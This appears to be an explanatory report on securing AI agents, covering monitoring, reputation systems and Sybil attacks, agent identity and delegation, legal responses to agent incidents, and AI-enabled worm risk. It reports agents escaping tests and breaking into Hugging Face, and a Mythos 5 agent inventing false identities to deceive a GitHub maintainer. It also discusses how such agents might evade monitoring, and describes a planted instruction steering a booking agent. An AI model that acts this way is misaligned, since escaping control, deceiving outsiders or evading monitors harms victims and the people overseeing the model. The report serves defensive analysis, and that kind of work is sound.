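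Other programs now monitor the agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and expects them to pause the work if they can't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The company says this monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made that judgement in hindsight, knowing what to look for. Monitoring an agent's reasoning may also work less well if the agent has wrongly convinced itself that its targets are simulated, as Mythos 5 did.

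The GitHub case needed a different remedy because the agent did not need to escape. AISI now requires staff to justify giving an agent internet access, and is adding finer controls to its simulated test networks. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test, and extra checks that each task can be solved as intended. These measures make the tests safer but could make them less realistic, since a criminal's agent would have full use of the internet.

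### An owner who wants the agent loose

AISI's sandbox protected AISI's other systems, but not the GitHub maintainer whom the agent tried to deceive. A sandbox protects the computer that uses it, but it protects outsiders only if the operator also limits the agent's connections. OpenAI and AISI had good reason to limit them after July, but a criminal who runs an open-weight model on private hardware has no such reason and can give the model an unrestricted connection and every available tool.

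Building restrictions into the agent's harness would not solve this, because a hostile operator can remove whatever the developer put there. This is the malicious host problem, which once worried the owners of mobile agents but here works in the criminal's favour.

Potential victims can still restrict what strangers do on their systems, even without knowing anything about the agent involved. An online shop can run its payment system on a separate machine, limit how many requests each visitor makes, and ship nothing until the money arrives. But it can't block every stranger without losing new customers.

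## Can reputation systems expose bad agents?

A reputation system helps people decide whether to deal with a stranger by collecting reports of the stranger's past conduct and turning them into a score. The auction site eBay was asking buyers and sellers to rate each other in the 1990s. Researchers have since found better ways to combine ratings, as well as several reasons why a good score can mislead.

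### From ratings to a score

The obvious score is the share of an agent's dealings that went well, but that gives a newcomer with one good sale a perfect record. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula that is more cautious when there are few ratings:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

An agent with no history scores 0.5, and one good dealing raises the score to 0.67. Eight good dealings and two bad ones give a score of 9/12, or 0.75. With 80 good and 20 bad, the score is 0.79, close to the plain average of 0.80.

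The formula comes from probability theory. If every success rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely before the first dealing, the score is the success rate to expect after seeing the ratings. This assumes that each dealing has the same chance of going well, but a dishonest agent can choose when to cheat.

Jøsang and Ismail also let the operator of a reputation system weight each rating. Ratings can count for more when they come from agents with good reputations or concern expensive transactions, and for less as they get older.

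### How EigenTrust decides whom to believe

On the file-sharing networks of the early 2000s, no central company collected ratings, and malicious users answered searches with fake or infected files. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes how the users' computers, called peers, can together calculate a reputation score for each peer. Each peer's opinion counts in proportion to its own score.

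A peer first subtracts its bad downloads from its good ones for every other peer, and treats a negative result as zero. It then divides these numbers by their total, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1. This stops a malicious peer from gaining influence by reporting a million good downloads from a friend. EigenTrust combines the results with the equation

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

Here t is the list of scores, which add up to 1. Each row of the table C shows how one peer divides its trust among the others. Multiplying Cᵀ, which is C with its rows and columns swapped, by t adds up the trust each peer receives, weighted by the scores of the peers that give it. The list p divides trust among a few peers chosen in advance as trustworthy, such as those of the network's founders. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the result comes from p rather than ratings.

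A rater's influence depends on its own score, so the scores appear on both sides of the equation. The software therefore starts with guessed scores and repeats the calculation until they stop changing. This took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 peers.

A network of four peers shows what p is for. Peer A trusts only B, and B splits its trust equally between A and C. C and D collude and trust only each other. If a = 0, half of the trust that B passes on in each round goes to C, and neither C nor D passes any back. All the trust eventually ends up with the colluding pair, although no honest peer trusts D.

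Now let a = 0.2 and make A the only peer trusted in advance. The equation becomes

- A = 0.4B + 0.2
- B = 0.8A
- C = 0.4B + 0.8D
- D = 0.8C

The solution is about 0.29 for A, 0.24 for B, 0.26 for C and 0.21 for D. The colluding pair, C and D, still holds 47% of the trust, and C scores higher than the honest B. Raising a to 0.5 cuts the pair's share to 14%, but the scores then depend more on the choice of A and less on how the agents have behaved. The pair has a share only because B mistakenly trusts C. If B stopped, both colluders' scores would fall to zero.

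### EigenTrust in simulations

Kamvar and colleagues tested the EigenTrust reputation system in a simulation of a small file-sharing network. When 40% of the peers were malicious and always supplied fake files, about 87% of downloads were fake without a reputation system and about 10% with EigenTrust. Good peers supplied many of the remaining fakes by mistake, since the simulation assumed that 5% of their files were faulty. Malicious peers gained little by vouching for each other, because none of the peers trusted in advance belonged to their group. Without those trusted peers, collusion raised the malicious peers' scores sharply.

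Malicious peers did better by behaving well some of the time. When they made up about a quarter of the network, they did the most damage by supplying genuine files half the time, which made 28% of all downloads fake. Some could also act as "spies", supplying only genuine files and using the trust they earned to vouch for partners that supplied fakes. Together, the spies and their partners got about 5,000 fake files downloaded for every 500 genuine ones they provided, twice as many as when each peer supplied both kinds.

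The system also had to give newcomers a chance. When peers always downloaded from the highest-scoring source, a single peer ended up handling almost every request it could answer. Kamvar and colleagues therefore made the choice partly random and reserved a 10% chance for peers with a score of zero. An attacker could exploit this by creating thousands of new peers that each supplied one fake file and disappeared. Honest newcomers would then hardly ever be chosen. Kamvar and colleagues suggested making new identities harder to create, for example by requiring the solution to a puzzle that computers of the time could not solve.

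These simulations assumed that the scores were calculated correctly. In the full design, several peers calculate each score and the majority decides, so a group controlling more than 40% of the network could influence the result.

### Building a good name and then cheating

Someone who is willing to lose a good reputation can make money by using it to cheat. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by making honest sales and praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before paying, but nothing in the ratings had pointed to fraud.

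Giving old ratings less weight exposes a change in conduct sooner. If an agent makes 50 honest sales and then cheats five buyers, the basic formula still gives it a score of 0.89. If each new rating reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a fifth, the score drops to 0.38. But the five buyers have already lost their money, and the fading also helps the agent recover its reputation. Ten more honest sales bring the score back to 0.81.

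Giving more weight to expensive sales would have made the painting fraud harder to prepare, since the sellers would have needed a record of honest sales at similar prices. This weighting would not help against an agent that rarely misbehaves but does enormous damage when it does. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledged that EigenTrust did not address a peer that sends a virus with every hundredth file. After 99 good downloads and one infected one, such a peer would score 0.98 under the beta formula.

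### Leaving a bad name behind

An agent with a ruined reputation can return under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much this harms everyone else. In their model, players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, they get 1 point each, and if both cheat, they get nothing. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2 points, and the partner loses 1. After each round, a fixed share of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

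If nobody can change names, players can refuse to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous round, and almost everyone behaves well. If players can change names freely, one can cheat, collect 2 points and return as an apparent newcomer. All players could respond to any cheating by refusing to cooperate from then on. That would deter deliberate cheats, but a single mistake or one person who enjoys causing trouble would end cooperation for good.

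A sturdier arrangement makes newcomers "pay their dues". Established players sometimes take advantage of newcomers until the newcomers have a record of their own. This makes cheating unprofitable, because a cheater who starts again has to go through the same treatment. If α is the share of players who leave each round, the average score falls from 1 to about 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95 if 10% leave. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better.

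So honest newcomers are at a disadvantage because others can't tell them from returning cheats. On eBay, they might have to accept a lower price or wait longer for a delivery. The loss is small in the model, but so is the gain from cheating, which is one extra point per round. A fraudster who can make $5,000 from one deception won't be deterred by having to sell a few items cheaply under the next name.

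Charging a fee for each name has a similar problem, because a fee high enough to deter wealthy cheats may keep out honest people with less money. Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person a single pseudonym for each community. They compare issuing the pseudonym to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. An official checks who the applicant is and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto a letter inside that the official never reads. The applicant can then prove that the pseudonym is genuine without revealing whose it is. Having only one pseudonym stops people from starting again under a new name in the same community, but somebody must first check that each applicant is a real person who has not applied before.

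### Why ratings may be false

Even honest customers may not report what happened. Friedman and Resnick note that eBay users hesitated to leave bad ratings because the other party might retaliate with one. Paying people to agree with other raters makes the problem worse. Loiseau's lecture course *Network Economics* (2016) gives the example of a product that is equally likely to be good, satisfying 85% of buyers, or poor, satisfying 45%. A dissatisfied buyer should conclude that the product is probably poor, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of being satisfied. If the site rewards agreement, the dissatisfied buyer therefore does best by claiming to be satisfied.

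A method called peer prediction removes that incentive. The site uses each buyer's report to forecast another buyer's rating, and pays the first buyer according to the forecast's accuracy. The forecast chance that the other buyer is satisfied is 54% after a complaint and 71% after praise. The dissatisfied buyer now earns more on average by telling the truth, as long as the others do too. But raters can also settle into always giving the same answer, and a seller's accomplices may care more about the next sale than about the reward for accuracy.

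A seller doesn't need real accomplices if it can mount a Sybil attack, in which its own false identities vouch for it.

### Which scores can resist false identities?

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric method of calculating scores from a network of trust can prevent agents from gaining by creating false identities, unless it gives everyone the same score. A method is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of who trusts whom, not on who the agents are.

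A fraudster can defeat a symmetric method by building a duplicate of the whole network, with a puppet in the position of its most trusted member. The method cannot tell the duplicate from the original, so it has to give the puppet the same score as the real person. Loiseau adds the stronger result that no symmetric method is safe, even if each attacker can create only one extra identity.

A reputation system must treat some agents differently to stop agents from gaining through false identities, but that alone is not enough. EigenTrust with A trusted in advance is not symmetric, yet C still gains from the false identity D. If D did not exist and C trusted nobody, EigenTrust would pass C's trust on to A by default, and the scores would be 0.47 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.15 for C. By creating D and exchanging trust with it, C's owner raises C's score to 0.26, which is higher than B's new score.

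Some methods do better by measuring trust from a chosen starting point, such as the agent that is asking. One treats trust as a flow and measures how much can reach each agent. False identities can't increase the flow to their owner, because all of it must pass through links from honest agents. The owner may still overtake a rival by cutting off trust that it used to pass on to the rival. Another method, PathRank, scores each agent by the shortest chain of trust leading to it, and Loiseau reports that false identities can't improve an agent's rank.

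These methods give up a single public score for each agent. Two buyers may see different scores for the same seller, and a buyer with no connections sees none. In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) conjecture that some such sacrifice is unavoidable because no reputation system can at once apply generally, do without a trusted authority and resist false identities.

### Public registries of AI agents

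Developers have already built a reputation system for AI agents without settling these problems. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering agents on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain without a central owner. It has run on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, since January 2026. One registry gives each agent an identity, and another records feedback from its customers. The standard also includes a third registry, where independent checkers would record whether an agent had done its work properly, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found no working version on the blockchains it examined.

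Few customers leave ratings. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) counted 980 feedback records from 197 addresses in the system's early days. Most ratings also lack evidence that the rater was a customer. *AgentValve* (2026) cites a study by Xiong and colleagues of the registries on three blockchains, which found that over 98% of feedback records contained neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. Submitting such a record typically cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Chain, another blockchain.

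At those prices, posting 208 fake positive ratings would cost about $11 on Ethereum and less than $1 on BNB Chain. That is enough to raise an agent's beta score to 0.95 even if ten customers have reported that it defrauded them.

ERC-8004 also makes each agent's identity a token that its owner can transfer. This is convenient for someone selling a legitimate business, but it lets a fraudster buy a well-rated agent instead of spending months earning good ratings.

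### Scores based on payments

A reputation is harder to fake if every recommendation costs real money. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on payments made through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services automatically. Their data covered 66 million payments between March and August 2026, worth $6.1 million in total. The median payment was one cent, so hiring someone to check each job was impractical, since a check can cost $1 or more.

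Anduin starts from sellers that the buyer has already paid, finds their other customers, and looks at where else those customers spend money. Counting payments alone would be no use, because a seller can pay itself from false accounts.

For example, a buyer's agent has paid a translation service $10, and another customer has paid the same service $4 and a weather service $6. Anduin's basic method gives the weather service a score of 4, the smallest of the three amounts. A fraudster imitating that customer would have to pay the translation service $4 and would not get it back. False accounts can't raise the score above 10, the amount the buyer has spent.

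This strict limit gives many sellers the same maximum score, so the researchers also tried looser versions that rank sellers more usefully. For 23.6% of buyers, the best version gave first place to the seller they actually tried next, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers. In simulations, manipulating the best version cost 20% of what the targeted buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for a standard recommendation method that counts shared customers regardless of how much they spend.

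That is a large improvement, but an attack may still cost little in dollars. The average buyer in the data had spent about $37 in total, and 20% of that is around $7.50. An attacker would pay this for a chance to steal $100. The test also measured whether Anduin could predict which seller a buyer would pay, and people sometimes pay sellers that cheat them. The research was done at Circle, which issues the digital currency used for most of these payments, and the method depends on the kind of payment records that Circle's business produces.

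Anduin also assumes that the attacker doesn't control any seller the buyer already uses. An attacker could break that assumption by running an honest translation service and then directing its customers to a fraudulent service, much as EigenTrust's spies vouched for their partners. The old problem of rating new sellers also remains, since Anduin can't rate a seller until a suitable customer has paid it.

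### If the agent changes overnight

All these methods work only if past conduct helps predict future conduct. An AI agent can change more quickly than a person or company, because its operator can replace its model or rewrite its instructions in minutes and keep the same name and ratings. The agent may also change without the operator's knowledge if the provider updates the model or an outsider plants something in the agent's memory.

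An agent can do a lot of harm before its score falls much. If one with 1,000 good dealings defrauds its next 100 customers, the beta formula still gives it 0.91. A busy agent could defraud that many customers in an hour, before any of them has complained. Fading would lower the score faster, but only once the complaints arrived.

Good conduct in familiar situations may also be weak evidence of good conduct in unusual ones. For example, ordinary customers' reviews of Mythos 5 would probably have given no warning that it might invent false identities, as it did on GitHub. Good records from a thousand agents that share a model would not be independent evidence either, since the same unusual input might mislead all the agents.

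A reputation system could start a new record whenever an agent's model or instructions change. But honest operators would then lose their reputations each time they installed a security fix, which would discourage them from installing fixes. Dishonest operators could leave changes unreported, since customers usually can't inspect the agent. Attaching the record to the operator makes more sense when the operator decides how the agent behaves, but it only works if customers can find out who the operator is.

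A good record is still useful because its owner can lose it. An operator that expects its agent's reputation to bring in another $1,000 of profit has little reason to lose it over a $50 fraud. Customers can therefore use a score to limit how much they risk in one transaction, even if they can't be sure the agent hasn't changed. This protects them much less against a hijacked agent, because the hijacker loses nothing when the owner's reputation is ruined.

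## Can agents be identified and their owners held to account?

Customers can punish a bad agent only if its operator can't return under another name. A digital signature lets a website recognize an agent that has visited before, but one operator can create a thousand signing keys in seconds and appear as a thousand unrelated agents.

### Why one party can pose as many

Douceur (2002) argued in *The Sybil Attack* that, without a trusted authority, it is practically impossible to prevent one participant in a large network from posing as many. The attack is named after a book about a woman with multiple personalities.

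A computer that communicates with unknown parties only through messages can get information about them from an authority, from its own tests or from other parties' reports. Douceur considered the case with no authority and showed how the other two sources fail.

Two strangers can prove that they are separate only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as each solving a hard puzzle at the same time. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer, so an attacker whose machine is 100 times as powerful can solve 100 puzzles in the same time and pass as 100 parties. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the machine for any number of false identities.

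Letting members vouch for newcomers makes it even easier to create false identities. Suppose a network admits any newcomer that ten existing members vouch for. An attacker who controls ten members can then admit any number of false ones. Even an attacker with one weak machine can get many false identities admitted if honest members test newcomers at different times. In a network of 1,000 honest members, the attacker can present a different name to each of 100 groups of ten, and each group will vouch for the name it tested.

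Douceur's model favoured the defenders by assuming that every message arrived, nobody could flood the network, and the attacker could not break the cryptography. It left out direct physical links between machines, because a known cable is a form of central identification. To keep false identities out, the members would need nearly equal computing power, and all of them would have to test every identity at the same time. They would also have to require each new identity to be vouched for by more members than there were dishonest or faulty ones in the whole network. Douceur proved the individual limits, but the claim that no large network can meet these conditions is a judgement about real networks. A small group of similar machines might meet them.

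Some systems implicitly rely on an authority. For example, a network that counts each internet address as one member depends on the organisations that hand out addresses. Douceur warned that an unrelated change could undermine such a system, and gave the example of a planned privacy feature that would make addresses less useful as identifiers.

### Raising the price of an identity

Douceur's result led many researchers back to certificates, in which an authority checks an applicant and signs a statement that a particular key belongs to that applicant. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, about half of the published papers either recommended certification or described the problem without solving it. The survey adds that certification works only if the authority gives each party exactly one certificate, and that Douceur offered no way to ensure this. Ordinary website certificates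 don't meet this condition, because they usually confirm only that the applicant controls a web address, and one person can own hundreds of addresses.

If a marketplace requires a $50 deposit for each agent, creating a thousand false identities ties up $50,000. But an operator who gets the money back after behaving well loses only the interest, so the deposit deters fraud only if someone can prove misconduct and keep the money. Like any fee for a new identity, a deposit also keeps out some honest people.

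Proof of personhood limits each person to one identity. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed that a government or other issuer check that each applicant is a real person who has not already applied. The person could then prove this to a website without revealing a name, and two websites could not tell that they were dealing with the same person. Friedman and Resnick similarly wanted each person to have a single pseudonym in each community.

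The owner of a personhood credential can still hand it to a program or sell it. The gangs behind romance-baiting scams already hold large numbers of people captive and could take their credentials. Still, a fraudster would need a thousand people to obtain a thousand credentials from one issuer, which is far harder than creating a thousand email accounts.

### Puzzles against junk mail

Access can be made conditional on solving a puzzle that takes computing time. Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that email software discard any message that arrives without a solved puzzle. The puzzle depends on the message, the time and the recipient, so the sender has to solve a new one for each copy. Each puzzle might take ten seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check.

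One of their puzzles asks for a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by a prime number. For example, which number's square leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23? One answer is 6, because 36 is 23 + 13. Anyone can try all the possibilities with numbers this small. If a prime number of more than 300 digits replaces the 23, finding an answer takes about a thousand multiplications by the methods known at the time, but checking it still takes only one.

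Spending ten seconds on a puzzle for each message hardly matters to someone who has just spent five minutes writing a letter, but it limits a computer to 8,640 messages a day. Dwork and Naor let senders of honest bulk mail pay an authority that knew a shortcut to the puzzles. Recipients could also exempt friends and newsletters from the puzzles.

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard they would have to be to stop spammers who steal processing time from other people's computers. The two answers were similar. At that difficulty, according to CircleID's summary, a significant number of honest users could not have sent their usual mail.

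If a computer had to spend ten seconds solving a puzzle for each message it sent, the Storm botnet would have needed about 1,550 infected computers working around the clock to send its 348 million pharmacy messages in 26 days. A five-minute puzzle would raise the number to about 46,000, which the largest botnets could still supply. But a small firm sending 500 messages a day from one computer would then need almost 42 hours of processing for each day's mail.

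CircleID reports that Dwork later agreed that hijacked computers made the puzzle scheme unusable. Other researchers tried to fix it by taking senders' reputations into account, since more than 95% of computers that suddenly start sending mail are sending spam. Established senders could then get easier puzzles, but honest newcomers would have to solve the hard ones. Puzzles would work no better against an AI agent that, like the Toronto worm, runs on its victims' processors.

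### Identifiers and permission slips for AI agents

A single AI model can run in millions of sessions for different people, so knowing which model or company is involved may not be enough to find the cause of an incident. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose an identifier for each instance, such as one chat session. Anyone dealing with the instance could look up information about it, which might include its operator, any safety certificates and a record of past incidents. They think identifiers make most sense for agents that can have large effects, for example by making payments or contacting people.

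*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a later paper led by Chan, compares these identifiers with the numbers an operating system gives to running programs. An administrator can use the number to stop one program without switching off the computer. An identifier could also link an agent to the helper agents it starts. An internet address does this less reliably, since many sessions can share one.

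An online shop swamped by an agent's price queries could report the agent's identifier to the company hosting it, which could then find the session and read its instructions.

An identifier does not show that the agent's owner agreed to its actions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes adding a signed permission to the existing systems that let people log in to one website with an account from another. One digital document identifies the person, another identifies the agent, and a third, the delegation, links the two and lists what the agent may do and when that permission expires.

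Web Bot Auth, a proposal that the internet company Cloudflare promoted in 2025, is meant to help websites identify automated visitors. These visitors have traditionally identified themselves by a name in each request, but anyone can use a well-known company's name. Under the proposal, visitors also sign their requests.

### A signed request from owner to website

Combining the two proposals, a woman's agent could book her flight from Dublin to Rome as follows.

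1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps the secret key and publishes the public one on its own website.
2. The woman logs in and approves a delegation. It allows this agent to buy one ticket to Rome on Friday for up to €150, and expires at midnight.
3. The agent prepares a request to the airline. The company's software signs the airline's web address, the location of the public key, and the times when the signature was made and will expire.
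4. The airline fetches the public key and checks the signature. If someone has copied the request from a message to another airline, the web address doesn't match and the check fails. If the copy is too old, the airline rejects it.
5. The airline checks that the delegation is genuine, names this agent and covers a €140 ticket.
6. The airline sells the ticket and keeps both documents in case of a dispute.

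Web Bot Auth covers the company's keys and the signed request, but not the delegation. With Web Bot Auth alone, the airline can identify which company sent the agent, but not which customer. To find the customer, the airline would have to ask the company, which might refuse without a court order.

All the checks can pass even if the agent has been tricked. A planted instruction on a travel site could lead it to choose a worse flight at €149, and the airline would see a valid signature and a purchase within the limit. The delegation would still prevent the agent from spending €1,500.

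### Adoption so far

Some large companies have adopted signed requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites, and Cloudflare and Amazon Web Services offer website owners tools that check these signatures. Visa's system for purchases by AI agents builds on the same method. Standards for an agent's authority to act for a person are less advanced. In February 2026 NIST was still asking for comments on how organisations should identify their agents and control what they may do.

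Signing is still voluntary on the open web, and a person who runs OpenClaw at home can send it to most websites without a signature. Public blockchain registries are open to anyone, but an entry does not establish who owns the agent.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that adoption could come from existing duties to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, or from businesses requiring identification from agents with more important jobs. It also notes that demanding identification is harder for a website that also serves people and ordinary programs. For example, an online shop that blocked every visitor without a signature would lose nearly all its human customers.

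### Agents that won't identify themselves

Criminals will not register their agents truthfully, and an agent that has escaped its operator's control may not carry a signature. For example, an identifier would probably not have led Hugging Face to OpenAI any sooner unless OpenAI's network had attached one to all outgoing traffic.

Thieves can also steal identities. Criminals already steal access tokens in bulk, as the ShinyHunters case showed, and a stolen signing key would let the thief sign requests in the owner's name. Short expiry times limit the damage. Cancelling the key quickly also helps, but only after the owner notices the theft. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that certificate authorities have security weaknesses too.

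Honest people lose some privacy when their agents are identified. If an agent uses the same identifier everywhere, websites can combine their records of what its owner reads and buys. The identifier could also help an attacker single out a particular person's agent. Naming only the company behind the agent, as Web Bot Auth does, reveals much less, but it gives large agent companies an advantage over people who run their own agents. Whoever decides which signatures websites trust also becomes the kind of authority that Douceur thought was unavoidable.

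The best reply to these objections is that a website can benefit without identifying every agent. It can let unidentified visitors read pages and make small purchases, but require a signature or a personhood credential for anything riskier. Agents then gain less by staying anonymous. GitHub, for example, could let unknown accounts report faults but require more proof before they propose changes to widely used software. This would have made it harder for the Mythos 5 agent to invent several people who supported its malicious code.

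Limits have to apply to unidentified visitors as a group. If a concert site sells 10,000 tickets and allows two per unidentified visitor, an operator posing as 5,000 visitors can buy them all. If the site instead sells at most 1,000 tickets to unidentified visitors, the operator can buy no more than that, but honest fans who prefer to stay anonymous may then get none.

### Who answers in law when an agent harms a stranger?

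Identifying an agent can lead to its operator, but a court still has to decide whether the operator is responsible. That is easiest when a person used the agent to commit a crime. Robert Morris did not intend any damage, but he was guilty because he deliberately sent his worm into other people's computers. Responsibility is harder to decide in a case like OpenAI's, where nobody at the company told its agents to enter Hugging Face's computers.

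A California law in force since January 2026 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes an early attempt to use the law. In September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI for breaking California's computer crime law. It wants the court to forbid OpenAI from knowingly entering other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. It did not ask for damages.

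The new law doesn't prove the rest of LASST's case. The computer crime law applies to someone who gains access "knowingly and without permission", and OpenAI can argue that it did not know what its agents were doing. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST answers that the company already knew hundreds of agents were out of control. OpenAI staff had seen some agents reach the internet in May, but that doesn't show they knew the agents would attack Hugging Face. LASST must also show that it was itself injured, and it relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident. Hugging Face has a much more obvious injury but had not sued. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

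California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint accuses the company of testing its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (quoted in AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state wants the court to make OpenAI change its business practices (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta referred to 80 known incidents, and OpenAI said it was working on the problem, which it argued every major AI lab faces (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). That may be true, but similar failures at other labs would not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

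### Does the EU's AI Act cover an escape from a test?

The European Commission is considering formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to examine AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission's AI Office documents about the summer's incidents. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for more, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

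On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. The European Commission would say only that it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

The main dispute is over the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service if the agent escaped during development. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Act does not cover the testing phase, but argued that it applies once a model escapes and affects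 the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The text of the Act partly supports each side. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach the real world. But that phrase normally refers to a planned trial, and neither company planned for its agents to attack outsiders. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested instead treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

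The answer may also depend on the model. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, but it did sell GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) had already identified four readings that would support this view, but found the Act's separate exception for scientific research particularly complicated.

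The dispute affects what the public learns as well as who pays. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act required this report but may not require one in future cases. If Scannell's reading prevails, the Act will have the least effect during testing, when developers often switch off the safeguards that their customers' agents have. Victims of an escaped agent would then have to rely on other laws, such as hacking and negligence law.

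## Could a large outbreak be stopped?

Lawsuits and fines come long after an attack, whereas the Slammer worm reached most of its targets in ten minutes. If a malicious agent starts to spread widely, defenders have to limit the damage during the outbreak. They sometimes managed to slow earlier worms or cut them off from their authors, but found it much harder to remove every copy.

### How much damage could a worm do?

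In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), Halstead and Righetti of the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI estimated how much AI could add to the cost of worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. Their main examples are WannaCry, whose cost they put at roughly $1 billion, and NotPetya, at roughly $10 billion. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine in June 2017, but it also crippled companies elsewhere.

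Both worms used powerful attack software that the US National Security Agency had written and an outside group had leaked. Halstead and Righetti call such software an "elite exploit". It takes control of a computer remotely, needs no action by the user, and works on more than 10 million systems. They think such worms are rare mainly because very few people can write one. They therefore asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to do so, each working alone for three months. They assumed that anyone could download the AI model and that it would never refuse.

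Their model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most powerful states. For each class, they multiply the chance that it is able to launch a worm in a given year by the chance that it is willing. The result is p, the chance that the class attacks. Then

expected damage = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × D

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks, and D is the cost of the attack.

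Suppose there were only two classes of attacker, states and lone hackers. States have a 10% chance of attacking in a given year. Lone hackers are 80% likely to be willing but only 5% likely to be able, so their chance is 4%. The chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.9 × 0.96, or about 14%, and if an attack costs $10 billion, the expected damage is $1.4 billion a year. If AI raises the hackers' chance of being able to 50%, their chance of attacking rises to 40% and the combined chance to 46%. The expected damage is then $4.6 billion a year, of which AI is responsible for the extra $3.2 billion.

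The cost of an attack is hard to estimate. Halstead and Righetti compared several ways of working out how much damage a worst-case worm might have done.

| Method | Damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Let WannaCry keep doubling for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion | Ignores defenders and the slowdown as targets run out |
| Apply NotPetya's reported cost to Ukraine, 0.5% of GDP, to the whole world | $408 billion | Relies on an official's claim that nobody can check |
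| Replace 5% of the world's computers, the share reportedly destroyed in Ukraine | $25 billion | Leaves out lost business |
| Use scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's | $85 billion to $193 billion | Assumes the worm arrives by email, and explains some calculations poorly |

The third figure looks like a mistake, since replacing 100 million computers at the stated $500 each would cost $50 billion. Halstead and Righetti settled on a rough upper limit of $150 billion for the damage a worm could do today. They give a lower limit of $10 billion when discussing possible damage but use $1 billion when running the model.

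With these costs, the model implies that AI at the assumed level would add roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage. Halstead and Righetti also surveyed a small group of security experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion in 2026 at about 12%, or about 41% if AI reached that level. The median superforecaster's estimates were about 5% and 15%.

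The survey's estimates of total damage are less convincing. The median expert expected $15 billion of damage in 2026 without better AI and $67 billion with it. Halstead and Righetti consider the $15 billion estimate implausible, because destructive worms cost only about $1 billion a year on average between 2009 and 2025. If the experts overestimated the existing danger that badly, their $67 billion estimate is doubtful too.

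All these figures depend on AI reaching the assumed level. Most respondents expected this to happen around 2030, but they answered before Anthropic's Mythos models showed a large improvement in turning software flaws into working attacks. Halstead and Righetti now think the forecasts look too cautious.

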